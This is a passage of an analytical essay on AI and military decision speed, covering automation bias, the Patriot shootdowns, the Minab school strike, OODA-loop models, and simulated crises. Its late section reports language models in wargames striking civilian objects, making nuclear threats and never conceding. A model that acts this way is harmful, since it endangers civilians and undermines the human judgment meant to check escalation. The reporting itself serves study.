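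People can also trust a machine too little. Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues found in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015) that people who had watched an algorithm make mistakes often preferred a human forecaster, even after seeing the algorithm do better overall. A reviewer with this tendency could reject a correct warning that a building is a school. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), by Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues, analyzed 106 experiments and found that people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. Combining them tended to improve results when people were better than the AI at the task, and to worsen results when the AI was better. A force therefore has to find out whether its reviewers correct more mistakes than they introduce.

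Better design can help people reject bad advice from an AI. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested 199 people with an AI that was sometimes wrong. Those who had to make their own decision first, wait for the AI's answer or ask for it accepted fewer wrong recommendations than those who immediately saw the answer with an explanation, but they liked these versions of the system less. *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* (2008), a study of 24 engineering students by Elin Bahner and colleagues, found that those who had seen the system fail during training checked it more carefully later, though some still followed a wrong diagnosis.

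Both remedies take time, since a reviewer who forms an independent view first will spend longer on each target. A headquarters could also add known false targets to the queue and measure how many its reviewers reject, much as airports test X-ray screeners with images of weapons. A low rejection rate on these would mean that review is failing, which can't be inferred from a low rate on real targets because those targets may be good.

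### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Militaries had experience with automated air defence before any of these experiments. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot missile system shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people. On 23 March, a battery fired at a British Tornado returning to Kuwait, killing both crew members. The system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar.

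The British Ministry of Defence inquiry, published in 2004, found that the Tornado fitted the Patriot's broad criteria for such a missile and that the equipment that should have identified it as friendly had probably failed. The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew lacked a full picture of the airspace. They had about a minute to decide. The inquiry concluded that if they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its course changed.

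On 2 April, Patriot missiles hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot after the system mistook the jet for a ballistic missile. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger, writes in *Army of None* (2018) that an officer told a battery to make its launchers ready but did not order it to fire. The battery was in automatic mode, so it launched as soon as the launchers were ready. The officer was present and had made a decision, but did not expect it to cause a launch.

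The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that Patriot batteries had engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles during a campaign of about 41,000 coalition flights. When friendly aircraft so outnumber enemy missiles, even a low error rate can make a large share of alarms false. If the system had mistaken one flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would have raised about four false alarms alongside nine real ones, so nearly a third of its alarms would have been false. The board also found that the operating procedures were largely automatic and that the Army had trained crews to trust the software.

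Kahn, Emelia Probasco and Ronnie Kinoshita returned to the case in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (2024), a study for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology. They traced automation bias to the user's beliefs about a system (illustrated by Tesla drivers), the system's design (Airbus and Boeing cockpits) and the organisation that operates it (the Army's Patriot compared with the Navy's Aegis air-defence system). The Army relied more heavily on automatic operation, while the Navy kept its crews more involved.

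Keeping a crew involved does not always prevent mistakes. In 1988 the USS *Vincennes*, an American cruiser with Aegis, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people aboard. O'Connor (2026) recalls in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that investigations blamed errors by an overwhelmed crew. More human control would probably have helped the Patriot crews only if it had also given them better information or more time.

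### The strike on the school in Minab

The most serious known targeting failure in Operation Epic Fury came on its first morning, 28 February 2026, when missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. TIME (2026) reported that at about 10 a.m., during lessons, parents began to receive calls and messages asking them to collect their children. Less than an hour later, a missile destroyed the building while many parents were there. Witnesses told Iranian state media that another missile then struck while survivors were sheltering in a hall.

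Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* identifies the weapon as a Tomahawk, an American cruise missile, and reports that three hit the compound. It estimates that between 170 and 264 pupils were present. Airwars (2026), a group that investigates civilian casualties, counts at least two missiles and says they also hit a pharmacy next door. In its reconstruction, *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago* (95.5 WSB, 2026), the Associated Press could not establish how many missiles had hit the school itself.

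No one has published a complete list of the dead either. Reuters (2026) reported a figure from Iranian officials in March, and Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* gave one from state media in July. A letter from 25 senators asking for the Pentagon's findings (U.S. Senate, 2026) cited press reports. The main counts differ as follows.

| Deaths | Origin of the figure | Source |
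|---|---|---|
| 168 children | Iranian officials | Reuters |
| 168 children and 14 adults | Iranian state media | Cohen |
| About 175, including at least 108 children | A network of Iranian teachers' unions | TIME |
| At least 175, including about 120 children | Press reports | U.S. Senate |
| At least 157, most of them children | Airwars, as of October 2026 | Airwars |
| 156, including 120 children | Newsweek, November 2026 | O'Connor |

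The official Iranian figure for children alone is higher than the last two totals, so the disagreement goes beyond whether to include adults. *Amnesty's research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026) reports that Amnesty International could not independently corroborate any toll because it had been unable to inspect the site or interview those affected there.

The intended target was a base beside the school that belonged to the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, part of Iran's military. CNN traced the site's history through satellite images, according to *知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告*, a summary by 袁 (2026) for the Chinese news agency Xinhua. In 2013 the school and base shared one compound. By 2016 a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance. Images from December 2025 clearly showed people playing in the schoolyard.

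In 2019, at least one American analyst noted that the site seemed to have changed from a naval facility into a school, according to press reports that the senators cited. The remark went into a digital tool that was not connected to the main targeting database. Analysts looked at the site several more times in later years, but nobody corrected the database.

Shortly before the war, two databases carried warnings that information on Iranian targets needed updating before use. Three people told CNN that senior Pentagon leaders were pressing officers for targets at the time. Analysts first updated information on the most threatening mobile targets, such as aircraft and missile launchers, and left many lower-priority sites with old data, some of it ten years old. Two of the sources said senior commanders bypassed the warnings for "expediency".

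This account rests on anonymous sources, and the Pentagon has not confirmed it. If it is right, commanders knew that their evidence was old and had some time to check it, since planning had lasted weeks, so a clearer display of each record's age might have changed little. Commanders needed enough analysts to check the lower-priority targets, or permission to leave unchecked targets off the list. A rule that removes a target until somebody has looked at a recent image also protects people better than a warning that a commander can bypass.

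### What investigators have found, and the role of AI

By early March, a preliminary assessment had found the United States at fault, a US official told NPR (Michigan Public, 2026). The military then opened a formal investigation, and an officer from outside CENTCOM submitted the findings in April. The Pentagon had not published them by 26 November, when O'Connor's article appeared. President Trump said in June that he had seen nothing to make him believe the United States was responsible, but conceded in July that old intelligence or an American mistake was possible. A UN fact-finding mission is conducting its own inquiry.

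Officials disagree about whether the military has investigated thoroughly enough. Cohen reports that analysts finished the first two stages of a standard damage assessment within a week. The third, in which the Defense Intelligence Agency usually reviews all the relevant intelligence, had not begun by early July because nobody had ordered it. One source said this stage could have run alongside the formal investigation. A US official replied that the investigation was meant to replace it and that the two could not run at the same time. The official blamed the delay since April on the need to examine years-old failures.

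No public evidence shows that an AI output caused the strike. According to Klare, officials told the New York Times in March that new technology was unlikely to be responsible and called the strike "human error in wartime". But his article also says that, according to CENTCOM's preliminary assessment, the school had entered an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision, though the article calls AI's role unclear. O'Connor writes that several news reports have blamed overreliance on AI, along with old intelligence and ignored warnings.

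Early accounts also differed about what the building was supposed to be. According to a version of the Washington Post's story in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), one person familiar with the strike said planners had identified it as a factory and approved it as a target, while another mentioned an arms depot nearby.

The explanation with the most supporting detail is an outdated entry and bypassed warnings, which could have happened without AI. A planner who copied the entry into a spreadsheet would have made the same mistake. AI could still have contributed by ranking the site high on a list, omitting the warning or encouraging commanders to expect many targets. Maven's records could settle the question if they include whether the software recommended the site, what it displayed and who approved the result.

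AI might also have prevented the strike by comparing the label "naval base" with the December images or finding the analyst's note from 2019. Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for such features and so do not get them. In his experience, civilian casualties often come from false assumptions that nobody challenges, and AI that copies existing procedures can speed up this kind of error. He thinks the biggest risk is that nobody checks the results of a strike afterwards, which makes the missing third review in Minab more serious.

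At a congressional hearing on 16 September 2026, witnesses warned that human approval may not be enough to keep AI-enabled decisions under control, according to Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, which held the hearing, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), listed Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace as a witness. In O'Connor's article two months later, Feldstein argued that operators have too little time to review the intelligence behind each target. He added that a single design flaw can have outsized effects because software now does so much of the work of turning intelligence into recommendations. Giving reviewers much more time would not solve this second problem, because a flaw that affects every recommendation may not make any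 one of them look unusual.

### Moving the judgment before the operation

If people cannot judge well during a fast operation, they could make more of the decisions before it begins. Burak Oktenli argues for this in *The Hour That Worked*, a commentary for the Royal United Services Institute, a British research institute. He compares Epic Fury with Operation Midnight Hammer, the American attack on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. Seven B-2 bombers dropped 14 bombs of 30,000 pounds each on Fordow and Natanz in about 25 minutes, while a submarine fired Tomahawk missiles at Isfahan.

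Before the lead pilot reached Fordow, planners had spent several years settling whether to attack the site, which weapon to use and how many to drop, and engineers had tested the bomb against deeply buried targets. People made these judgments when they had time and good information, and the crew carried them out. Midnight Hammer followed a script that left the crew little to decide. Oktenli notes that this was not pre-delegated authority in the strict sense, which gives a commander on the spot discretion to use force within set rules.

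He argues that AI sped up targeting in Epic Fury so much that it removed the time in which someone would have checked the data. The strike on Minab used information that was about nine years old. He acknowledges that such errors predate AI, citing the American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, but objects that nothing in the process forced anyone to ask whether the data was still correct.

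One objection is that Midnight Hammer was much easier, because it involved a few nuclear sites that intelligence agencies had watched for years, while Epic Fury hit more than 1,000 targets in a day. Oktenli accepts that this explains part of the difference, but replies that identifying the school only required someone to check the age of the record. This is a good reply for the school, but the number of targets still matters, because checking 1,000 records takes far more staff than checking three.

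Midnight Hammer is also weak evidence that its method prevents errors, because it involved only three sites. A careless process that picked the wrong site once in every 1,000 targets would still choose all three correctly 99.7 percent of the time. Oktenli observes that the operation produced no recorded governance failures, but that is little evidence of how the same method would perform across a large campaign.

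If CNN's reporting is right that two databases marked the information as needing an update before use, the process did require someone to check its age, and commanders bypassed that step. The school also seems to have been chosen as a target during planning before the war, not in a decision that AI had shortened to seconds. The comparison may therefore reflect the pressure to produce a long list more than the speed of the software.

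Another objection is that most combat cannot follow a detailed plan made in advance. A commander cannot spend years studying a rocket launcher that appeared this morning. Oktenli agrees, and asks only that every operation, however fast, include a point at which others can see who exercised authority and whether the data was valid. For a launcher, that might mean deciding beforehand that crews may attack it only if an image from the past ten minutes shows it away from houses. Because that decision covers a class of situations, someone or something must still check whether the launcher at hand meets the conditions.

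### Allied vetoes

Coalition operations also need a point of review. A national representative can hold a "red card", the right to refuse their country's part in a strike that would break that country's rules. To use it, the representative has to see the proposed target, the intelligence and the legal basis before the strike. Oktenli warns that AI could leave no moment for this and writes that NATO's standards do not yet explain how a red card should work in a fast targeting system.

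The problem gets worse as the number of strikes each country must examine rises. A representative who reviewed all 1,000 targets in a day, without a break, would have 86 seconds for each. One who reviewed only the 50 to which their country had contributed aircraft or intelligence would have almost 29 minutes for each. Limiting each country's review to the strikes it takes part in could therefore preserve the veto, but only if the system records whose intelligence went into each recommendation. When software combines data from many allies, a country may not know that it has helped to choose a target.

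Allies could also set some refusals in advance. A country might bar the use of its bases or data for attacks on power stations, or for any target without an image from the past month, and the shared software could block those strikes automatically. This would work well for rules that software can check, but less well for the policy adviser's "should we?", which may depend on something that happened that morning. Summers wants allied governments to agree which judgments must remain human before they fully integrate these systems, and to use AI to improve oversight as well as to speed up targeting. Planners would also know from such an agreement how much time to reserve for those judgments, since a country can't use a red card that needs 20 minutes if the process allows only two.

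## What happens when two accelerated forces meet

A force that sets time aside for judgment will usually act later than an opponent that does not. This delay is a greater disadvantage if the faster side tends to win. The best evidence that it does comes from a few tasks with hard deadlines, and the claim is weaker for larger decisions, but many advocates of military AI assume it is true.

### Deadlines that people cannot meet

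In 2017, John Allen, a retired US Marine general, and Amir Husain, founder of the AI company SparkCognition, predicted "hyperwar". The American Security Project, a research group in Washington, quotes their definition in *Hyperwar*: a conflict in which "human decision making is almost entirely absent" from the OODA loop and each cycle takes almost no time. The group expects people to benefit, because software that handles tactical decisions would leave them more time for strategic ones.

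Missile defence supports the claim best. The crew in the earlier air-defence example had less than seven seconds for each of ten fast missiles. If an interceptor takes 25 seconds to reach its target, the crew has only about four seconds per missile, so a crew that approves every shot will let some through, however good its judgment is. The Phalanx gun on American warships therefore has an automatic mode in which it finds, assesses and fires at targets by itself.

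Moving targets also set a deadline. A mobile launcher that drives off ten minutes after firing will escape a force whose cycle takes 15 minutes, but perhaps not one whose cycle takes eight. Michael Raska makes a similar case for speed in *Will AI-Driven “Super-OODA Loops” Revolutionise Military Strategy and Operations?* (2025), published by RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore. He writes that Ukrainian forces use AI to search drone footage in seconds instead of hours, and often strike before Russian troops can respond. He expects that within two decades uncrewed aircraft will plan together and manoeuvre before an enemy can detect them. The hope of gaining an advantage through speed is older than modern AI, and Raska links Boyd's ideas to the network-centric warfare of the 1990s, which joined up sensors and precision weapons to speed up decisions.

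In both examples, the benefit jumps when the cycle becomes shorter than the deadline and then almost stops growing. Cutting an eight-minute cycle to one minute adds little against a launcher that stays in place for ten. The examples are good evidence that a force must be fast enough for its task. Hyperwar implies the stronger claim that an advantage in speed keeps bringing benefits throughout a war.

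### When speed multiplies mistakes

Daniels (2021), in *Speeding Up the OODA Loop with AI*, argues that the idea of outpacing an enemy's loop assumes that the enemy makes decisions much as its opponent does. Guerrillas who are waiting for a foreign army to go home, for example, may not care how quickly that army plans its raids. He also argues that timing matters more than speed. Ambushers who fire at the first vehicle act sooner than those who wait for the whole column, but they usually achieve less. A force can also go through its own loop so quickly that its actions no longer relate to what the enemy is doing.

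Daniels also doubts that a model of two fighter pilots scales up to strategy. A pilot has few options and learns within seconds whether a turn worked, but a government that imposes a blockade may wait months to find out. Its allies also have their own OODA loops. Speed can also defeat the purpose of a strategic move. If a government bombs an opponent to make it negotiate, the opponent needs enough time and enough working communications to agree to talks. The confusion that Boyd wanted to cause in an enemy pilot would make that agreement harder to reach.

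Johnson (2022), in *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines*, locates the weakness of automation in orientation, the step Boyd thought the others depended on. Software predicts well when it has good data and the task stays the same, but an enemy reacts to each move and tries to make past data misleading. Johnson also argues that armed forces cannot automate tactics and keep strategy human, because a small tactical action can have large political effects.

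A rough calculation shows why bad orientation becomes more costly at speed. Suppose a system makes *r* targeting decisions an hour, a hidden fault makes a share *e* of them wrong, and *T* hours pass before somebody notices. The number of wrong decisions is then

*r* × *e* × *T*.

A force that makes 10 decisions an hour with a 2 percent error rate, and takes 10 hours to discover an error, makes two wrong decisions in that time. At 100 decisions an hour, it makes 20. If damage assessment also becomes ten times faster, the number falls back to two. Speed therefore does the least harm when a force speeds up checking results as much as producing targets. The US military has not clearly done this, since a standard review of the Minab strike had not begun four months later.

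*Agile, Antifragile, Artificial–Intelligence–Enabled Command and Control* (Simpson, El Sawah and colleagues, 2021) describes a related danger that it calls a fragility trap. A headquarters that uses AI mainly to respond faster may perform well on ordinary days and fail badly when something unexpected happens, because the software keeps recommending actions at full speed in a situation it does not recognise. Simpson and colleagues add that good command includes knowing when fighting is not a proportionate response. Boyd's loop has no step for this, and they prefer a later version by Berndt Brehmer that includes delays and criteria for stopping.

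Raska shares some of these worries despite his enthusiasm. He warns in the RSIS commentary that an AI system may mistake civilians for a threat, that an enemy can feed it false data, and that nobody may be clearly accountable for the result. He proposes stronger safeguards, while Johnson doubts that machines can perform the orient step reliably at all. Raska has the better argument about incoming missiles, because their speed and course reveal most of what a defender needs to know. Johnson is more persuasive about judging an opponent's intentions, because the evidence is sparse and the opponent may have planted some of it.

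### A mathematical model of competing loops

Alexander Kalloniatis and Mathew Zuparic, of Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group, have studied the contest mathematically. *Fixed points and stability in the two-network frustrated Kuramoto model* (2015) treats each decision-maker as an oscillator, something that repeats a cycle like the hand of a clock. The angle of the hand represents the person's stage in the loop. Physicists use the Kuramoto model to study how linked oscillators synchronise.

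There are two teams, Blue and Red. In slightly simplified notation, the equation for Blue's member *i* is

dβᵢ/d*t* = ωᵢ + σ Σⱼ *A*ᵢⱼ sin(βⱼ − βᵢ) + ζ Σₖ *M*ᵢₖ sin(ρₖ + φ − βᵢ).

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| βᵢ, βⱼ | Stages that Blue's members *i* and *j* have reached, as angles |
| ρₖ | Stage that Red's member *k* has reached |
| dβᵢ/d*t* | Speed at which *i* is moving round the loop at time *t* |
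| ωᵢ | Speed at which *i* would move alone |
| σ | Strength with which Blue's members adjust to one another |
| ζ | Strength with which Blue's members adjust to Red |
| *A*ᵢⱼ | 1 if *i* and *j* have a link, otherwise 0 |
| *M*ᵢₖ | 1 if *i* faces Red's member *k*, otherwise 0 |
| φ | Lead over Red that Blue is trying to achieve |
| Σⱼ, Σₖ | Sums over all Blue colleagues *j* and all Red opponents *k* |

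The σ term keeps Blue's members in step. If a colleague is slightly ahead, the sine is positive and *i* speeds up, and if the colleague is slightly behind, *i* slows down. The ζ term works the same way but pulls *i* toward a point φ ahead of the opponent. A Blue member who gets further ahead than that slows down, because Kalloniatis and Zuparic assume that lapping an opponent brings no benefit. Red's equation has the same form, with its own values and desired lead, ψ.

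In their main example, each team has 21 members. Blue is a hierarchy with one commander, four subordinates and 16 people below them. Each of those 16 faces one member of Red, which is a loose network with almost four times as many links as Blue. Blue's members have to adjust to each other much more strongly than Red's to stay in step (σ is 8 for Blue and 0.5 for Red). Kalloniatis and Zuparic compare this to the discipline and training of a traditional army. ζ is 0.4 for both sides.

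If each team stays in step internally and Red seeks no lead (ψ = 0), the equations reduce to a simple formula for Blue's steady average lead, α:

α = φ/2 + arcsin[*g* / (2*k* cos(φ/2))].

Here *g* is Blue's average natural speed minus Red's, and *k* is the average pull of one team on the other, 0.4 × 16/21 or about 0.305. If the two teams are equally fast, *g* is zero and Blue gets half the lead it wants, because Red keeps trying to catch up. In the example Red is slightly faster, with an average speed of 0.551 against Blue's 0.503, so *g* is −0.048. With these values, the formula gives the following results, where 360° is one full cycle.

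| Lead Blue seeks | Lead Blue gets |
|---|---|
| 36° | 13° |
| 90° | 39° |
| 148° | 57° |
| 169° | 29° |
| 171° or more | None that lasts, since Blue keeps slipping behind |

Blue can lead by at most about a sixth of a cycle. If it tries for a larger lead, its lead shrinks and eventually disappears.

In this model, a higher natural speed raises *g* and with it the lead, but only up to a point. Once *g* is larger than 2*k* cos(φ/2), the formula has no solution and Blue repeatedly laps Red, sometimes ahead in the cycle and sometimes behind. If Blue seeks a 90° lead, this happens when its natural speed is about 1.8 times Red's. The result is close to Daniels's picture of a force that has lost touch with its enemy. But the model assumes that lapping is useless, so it cannot show that a real army able to act ten times for each enemy action would gain nothing.

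Coordination can also fail. In another example, both sides seek a 45° lead, and Kalloniatis and Zuparic gradually increase ζ. The Red members who face Blue stay closely in step with it, but the rest of Red drifts away from them and breaks up when ζ rises above about 4.2. In military terms, front-line units may become so absorbed in responding to the enemy that their own headquarters can no longer work with them.

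Ahern, Zuparic and colleagues (2023), in *Unifying warfighting functions in mathematical modelling*, add casualties. They start from Lanchester's equations of 1916, in which each side loses strength in proportion to the other's remaining strength, and multiply Blue's firepower by

*O* × (1 + sin α)/2,

where *O* runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely Blue's members are in step. Red has the same factor with −α in place of α. If both sides are well coordinated, a 57° lead gives Blue 92 percent of its potential firepower and leaves Red with 8 percent. This large advantage is an assumption, so the more informative results concern how a side wins or loses its lead.

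In simulations of two equal forces of 2,100, the better-connected side, Red, won under a wider range of strategies, and a brief early lead could decide the battle. In another version, each side responded to losses by concentrating harder on the enemy's decision cycle. In one run, this destroyed Red's internal coordination and with it Red's firepower. A commander who responds to a setback by demanding ever faster reactions could plausibly cause the same breakdown.

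A contest with more than two parties is harder still. Zuparic, Angelova and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial decision strategies in multiple network phased oscillators*, added a neutral group, as in a counter-insurgency campaign. When the groups influenced one another strongly, Blue could lead both others across a wide range of settings. But pursuing an extreme lead over Red could leave Blue behind the neutral group, and only a very narrow range of settings let Blue lead both while keeping the neutral group ahead of Red. Cullen, Alpcan and Kalloniatis (2023), in *Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Decision Making*, let the two sides choose their strategies against each other. Success again depended on staying in step internally as well as outpacing the opponent.

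All of these papers use invented teams and illustrative numbers. More importantly, an angle records how far a decision has got, not whether it is right. A crew that quickly shoots down an airliner scores as well as one that quickly shoots down a bomber. The models are useful for thinking about tempo and coordination, but they leave out the objection that Johnson considers most serious.

### From a loop to a trigger

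Some systems skip parts of the loop. In *Untying the OODA Loop*, White (2026), of the US Army War College, argues that automation is turning the loop, in stages, into a straight line that he calls "Predict-Act". Sensors such as those of the F-35 fighter already merge observation and orientation into a single picture, and newer software forecasts what an enemy will do next. In the last stage, the software produces a prediction with a confidence score and acts, without a human decision at the time, as soon as the score passes a threshold that people set beforehand.

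White thinks this changes how a force wins. Boyd wanted a force to act and adapt until the enemy could no longer keep up, whereas a Predict-Act system tries to forecast the enemy's move and block it before it happens. White's examples already in use are air defences such as Aegis, Phalanx and Iron Dome, and Ukrainian drones that steer themselves in the last stage of an attack. These systems mostly predict where an object will be in a few seconds, which depends largely on its present speed and course. Predicting that an enemy is about to attack is harder because it requires judging intentions, so the success of these systems is weak evidence that a Predict-Act system could do it.

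A short calculation shows what the threshold should depend on. Let *F* be the harm from firing by mistake and *M* the harm from holding fire against a real attacker. Firing does less expected harm than waiting if the probability that the target is hostile exceeds

*F*/(*F* + *M*).

Suppose a missed attacker would kill 20 people. If the aircraft might instead be an airliner with 200 people aboard, the threshold for firing is 200/220, or 91 percent confidence that it is hostile. If it could only be an attacker or a friendly jet with a crew of two, the threshold is 2/22, or 9 percent. White similarly advises commanders to demand near-certainty in a tense crisis and accept less in a fast defensive battle. This approach works only if the confidence score is an accurate probability, and the three main dangers he identifies are all ways the score could be inaccurate or insufficient.

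The simplest way to exploit an automated system is deception. An enemy can feed it false signals that push its score over the threshold, provoking an attack or wasting its interceptors. An enemy who learns the threshold can also keep real attackers just below it. A fixed rule is easier to exploit than a human crew because it responds the same way every time.

Even without enemy interference, rare events are a problem for a system trained on past data, because it has few or no examples of them. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported five American nuclear missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because he did not think the United States would start a war with only five missiles. The satellites had registered sunlight on clouds as launches. Nothing would have prompted a system acting on its own confidence level to check whether the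 attack made sense. Petrov could not be sure, but his training and general knowledge gave him grounds for doubt.

The last danger comes from algorithms that react to each other. Suppose each side's system answers any hostile move with one that is 20 percent stronger. After 13 responses, the moves are more than ten times as strong as the first one. Reaching that point takes about two weeks if governments need a day for each response, which gives diplomats time to intervene. If the systems respond in five seconds, it takes just over a minute. Whether people need to intervene depends on how the systems are set to respond. If each response is 20 percent weaker than the last, the conflict dies down on its own, and faster systems end it sooner.

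Johnson draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow to explain why such failures are hard to contain. Perrow called a system tightly coupled when a change in one part quickly affects others. When the system is also complex, nobody can foresee every way it might fail, and there is little time to recover once it does. Two opposing networks of sensors and weapons would form such a system even if each side had tested its own half thoroughly.

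### The flash crash and the missing exchange

The usual example of interacting algorithms is the stock-market "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, which White cites as a warning. Automated traders reacted to one another and wiped out roughly a trillion dollars of value within minutes, too fast for anyone to intervene.

The joint report of the two US market regulators, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, traces the crash to an investment firm's program that began selling 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 index, worth about $4.1 billion, at 2:32 p.m. The program aimed to sell at 9 percent of recent trading volume, regardless of price. High-frequency traders bought many of the contracts and quickly resold them to each other, which raised the trading volume and so made the program sell faster. The Dow Jones index fell by almost 1,000 points before recovering most of the loss.

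The comparison with war holds in one important respect. Each program did roughly what it was designed to do, and the damage came from how the programs interacted. Testing either side's software alone could have missed the problem, and the same would be true of two air-defence networks facing each other across a border.

The comparison fails when it comes to stopping. At 2:45:28 p.m., an automatic safeguard at the Chicago exchange halted trading in the contracts for five seconds, and prices soon began to recover. Exchanges later cancelled thousands of trades made at absurd prices. Two armies have no common operator that can halt them both, and nobody can undo a missile strike. Traders who no longer trusted their data could also leave the market, but a garrison under attack cannot leave the fight.

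In other ways war is safer than a stock market, because trades take effect at once, while a bomber may need hours to reach its target, which leaves time to call the other side's government. White's "flash war", in which both sides slide into conflict within seconds, is therefore most plausible between forces already within range of each other, such as warships in a narrow strait, and between systems that attack computers. Rivals can also agree on some restraints beforehand, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in their 1972 agreement on preventing incidents at sea, but each side still has to carry out those restraints itself.

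### Thresholds, stress tests and circuit-breakers

White wants commanders to set these limits before a fight begins. Besides thresholds, he proposes teams that try to fool their own side's systems, and surprise audits in which staff reconstruct by hand how a machine reached its plan. He also wants automatic circuit-breakers and filters that warn commanders of possible deception. When a system is uncertain, he would have it fall back to a defensive or silent standby posture.

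Stress tests should work well against tricks that the testers can imagine but are weaker against new ones, so a force would need to repeat them as the enemy adapts. Simpson and colleagues would go further by constantly injecting small shocks into the command system, recording how it responds and strengthening it beyond what each shock required. They call a system that improves in this way "antifragile", a term borrowed from the writer Nassim Taleb. The approach depends on people having time to learn from the shocks, and on the shocks being small enough not to leave a headquarters blind during a real attack.

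Circuit-breakers are harder to use in war because they stop only one side. Suppose an air-defence network stops firing automatically after 20 shots in a minute. The rule would end a runaway exchange, but an enemy could exploit it by sending 20 cheap decoys and then attacking the undefended base.

The difficulty is smaller if the breaker applies only to attacks. A network could keep intercepting missiles but wait for a person's approval before striking the launchers that fired them. Waiting ten minutes to strike back usually does less harm than missing an interception, so a country could adopt this rule without trusting its opponent to do the same. The rule would also weaken escalation, because intercepting a missile kills nobody on the other side's territory. It is harder to apply when a launcher is about to fire again, since destroying it is then both attack and defence.

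### Language models in simulated crises

Daniels reports that in a 2020 RAND wargame, machine-speed decisions led to quicker escalation, and machines responded less well than people to signals that an opponent wanted to de-escalate.

The first prominent studies of language models followed in 2024. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues, tested five models, each playing eight fictional countries for 14 simulated days. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases used nuclear weapons. *Human vs. Machine*, by Max Lamparth and colleagues, compared models with 214 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models and experts broadly agreed but differed on particular actions, and the models could be more aggressive. Both studies used models that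 are now obsolete, so their results are useful mainly as a baseline.

Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, ran 90 simulated crises in three regions to study which targets GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5 and LLaMA-3.1 would choose. All three models attacked civilian objects, which the law of war forbids. LLaMA-3.1 chose an average of 3.47 such strikes per simulation and Gemini-2.5 chose 0.90. Drinkall also scored each strike by its likely civilian casualties. The average score rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones, so a test of only the early turns would have made the models look safer than they were.

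The concern remains with newer models. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) reports on simulated nuclear crises played by models including GPT-5.2 and Claude, and ranks their actions on a scale where 450 is the first use of tactical nuclear weapons and 1,000 is all-out nuclear war. Every model made nuclear threats. Nuclear use was less common, though the models were often willing to use tactical weapons, and all-out war was rare. Claude never went above 850. No model offered even a symbolic concession when it was losing. The paper suggests that training may have taught the models to escalate but not to give in, or that they treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation.

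GPT-5.2 reached 1,000, the level for all-out war, in two games but did not choose it in either. It chose 950, a final nuclear warning, in one game and 725, an expanded nuclear campaign, in the other. The simulation then added a random accident that raised both to 1,000. How often such games end in all-out war therefore depends partly on how many accidents the designers include. Real leaders face accidents too, and after a model picks 950, even a small one could lead to all-out war.

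These studies use different scenarios and scoring from the 2024 work, so their results can't show whether models have become more or less dangerous over time. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) may make such comparisons easier. It tests leading models on escalation, the spread of nuclear weapons and arms control.

The simulations show that models differ, so a military that chooses a supplier is also choosing how its software tends to behave in a crisis. They also suggest that if a model never concedes when it is losing, a staff that asks it for three options may get three ways to keep fighting. A commander could reduce this risk by requiring at least one option that lowers tension.

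These games are a much poorer guide to how often a real command would escalate. A model usually plays a whole government and chooses from a menu that the researchers wrote. A real headquarters has lawyers, allies and elected leaders, and people who may die if it is wrong. Its software may also have been specially trained. Human staff would filter out some bad advice, though the experiments on overtrust suggest they would also accept some of it.

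The games also provide little evidence about speed. In Rivera's games, for example, every country moved once per simulated day, so none could act twice while another was still deciding. To test the idea of hyperwar, researchers would have to give otherwise equal sides different amounts of time to decide, then measure how often the faster side won and how often the crisis escalated further than either side intended.

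## Delegating decisions to subordinates and to machines

A force that cannot wait for headquarters has to let subordinates or machines act without asking. Armies learned to delegate decisions to subordinates before they had radios. Their method relies on the judgment of junior officers, so its value for machines depends on how much of that judgment software can supply.

### Orders for officers out of reach

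Napoleon defeated the Prussian army at Jena in 1806. According to *ADP 6-0* (2019), the U.S. Army's manual on command, the officers who then reformed the defeated army realised that a commander in the field often understood a battle better than the general staff did. After decades of debate and three wars, the German army wrote their approach into its drill regulations of 1888. Germans call it *Auftragstaktik*, and English-speaking armies call it mission command. A superior sets a goal, a deadline and the resources, and the subordinate chooses the method. Officers had to respond to what they saw, even if that meant breaking an earlier instruction.

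*The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process*, an article in The Defence Horizon Journal, traces the delegation of decisions to subordinates mainly to the technology of the time. Armies had become too fast and too spread out for one person to direct. If a rider needs three hours to reach headquarters and three to return, the reply arrives six hours after the report was sent. The US Army drew the same conclusion in its 1905 field regulations. When an order would take a long time to arrive, the writer was to avoid detail, stress the object and "leave open the means to be employed".

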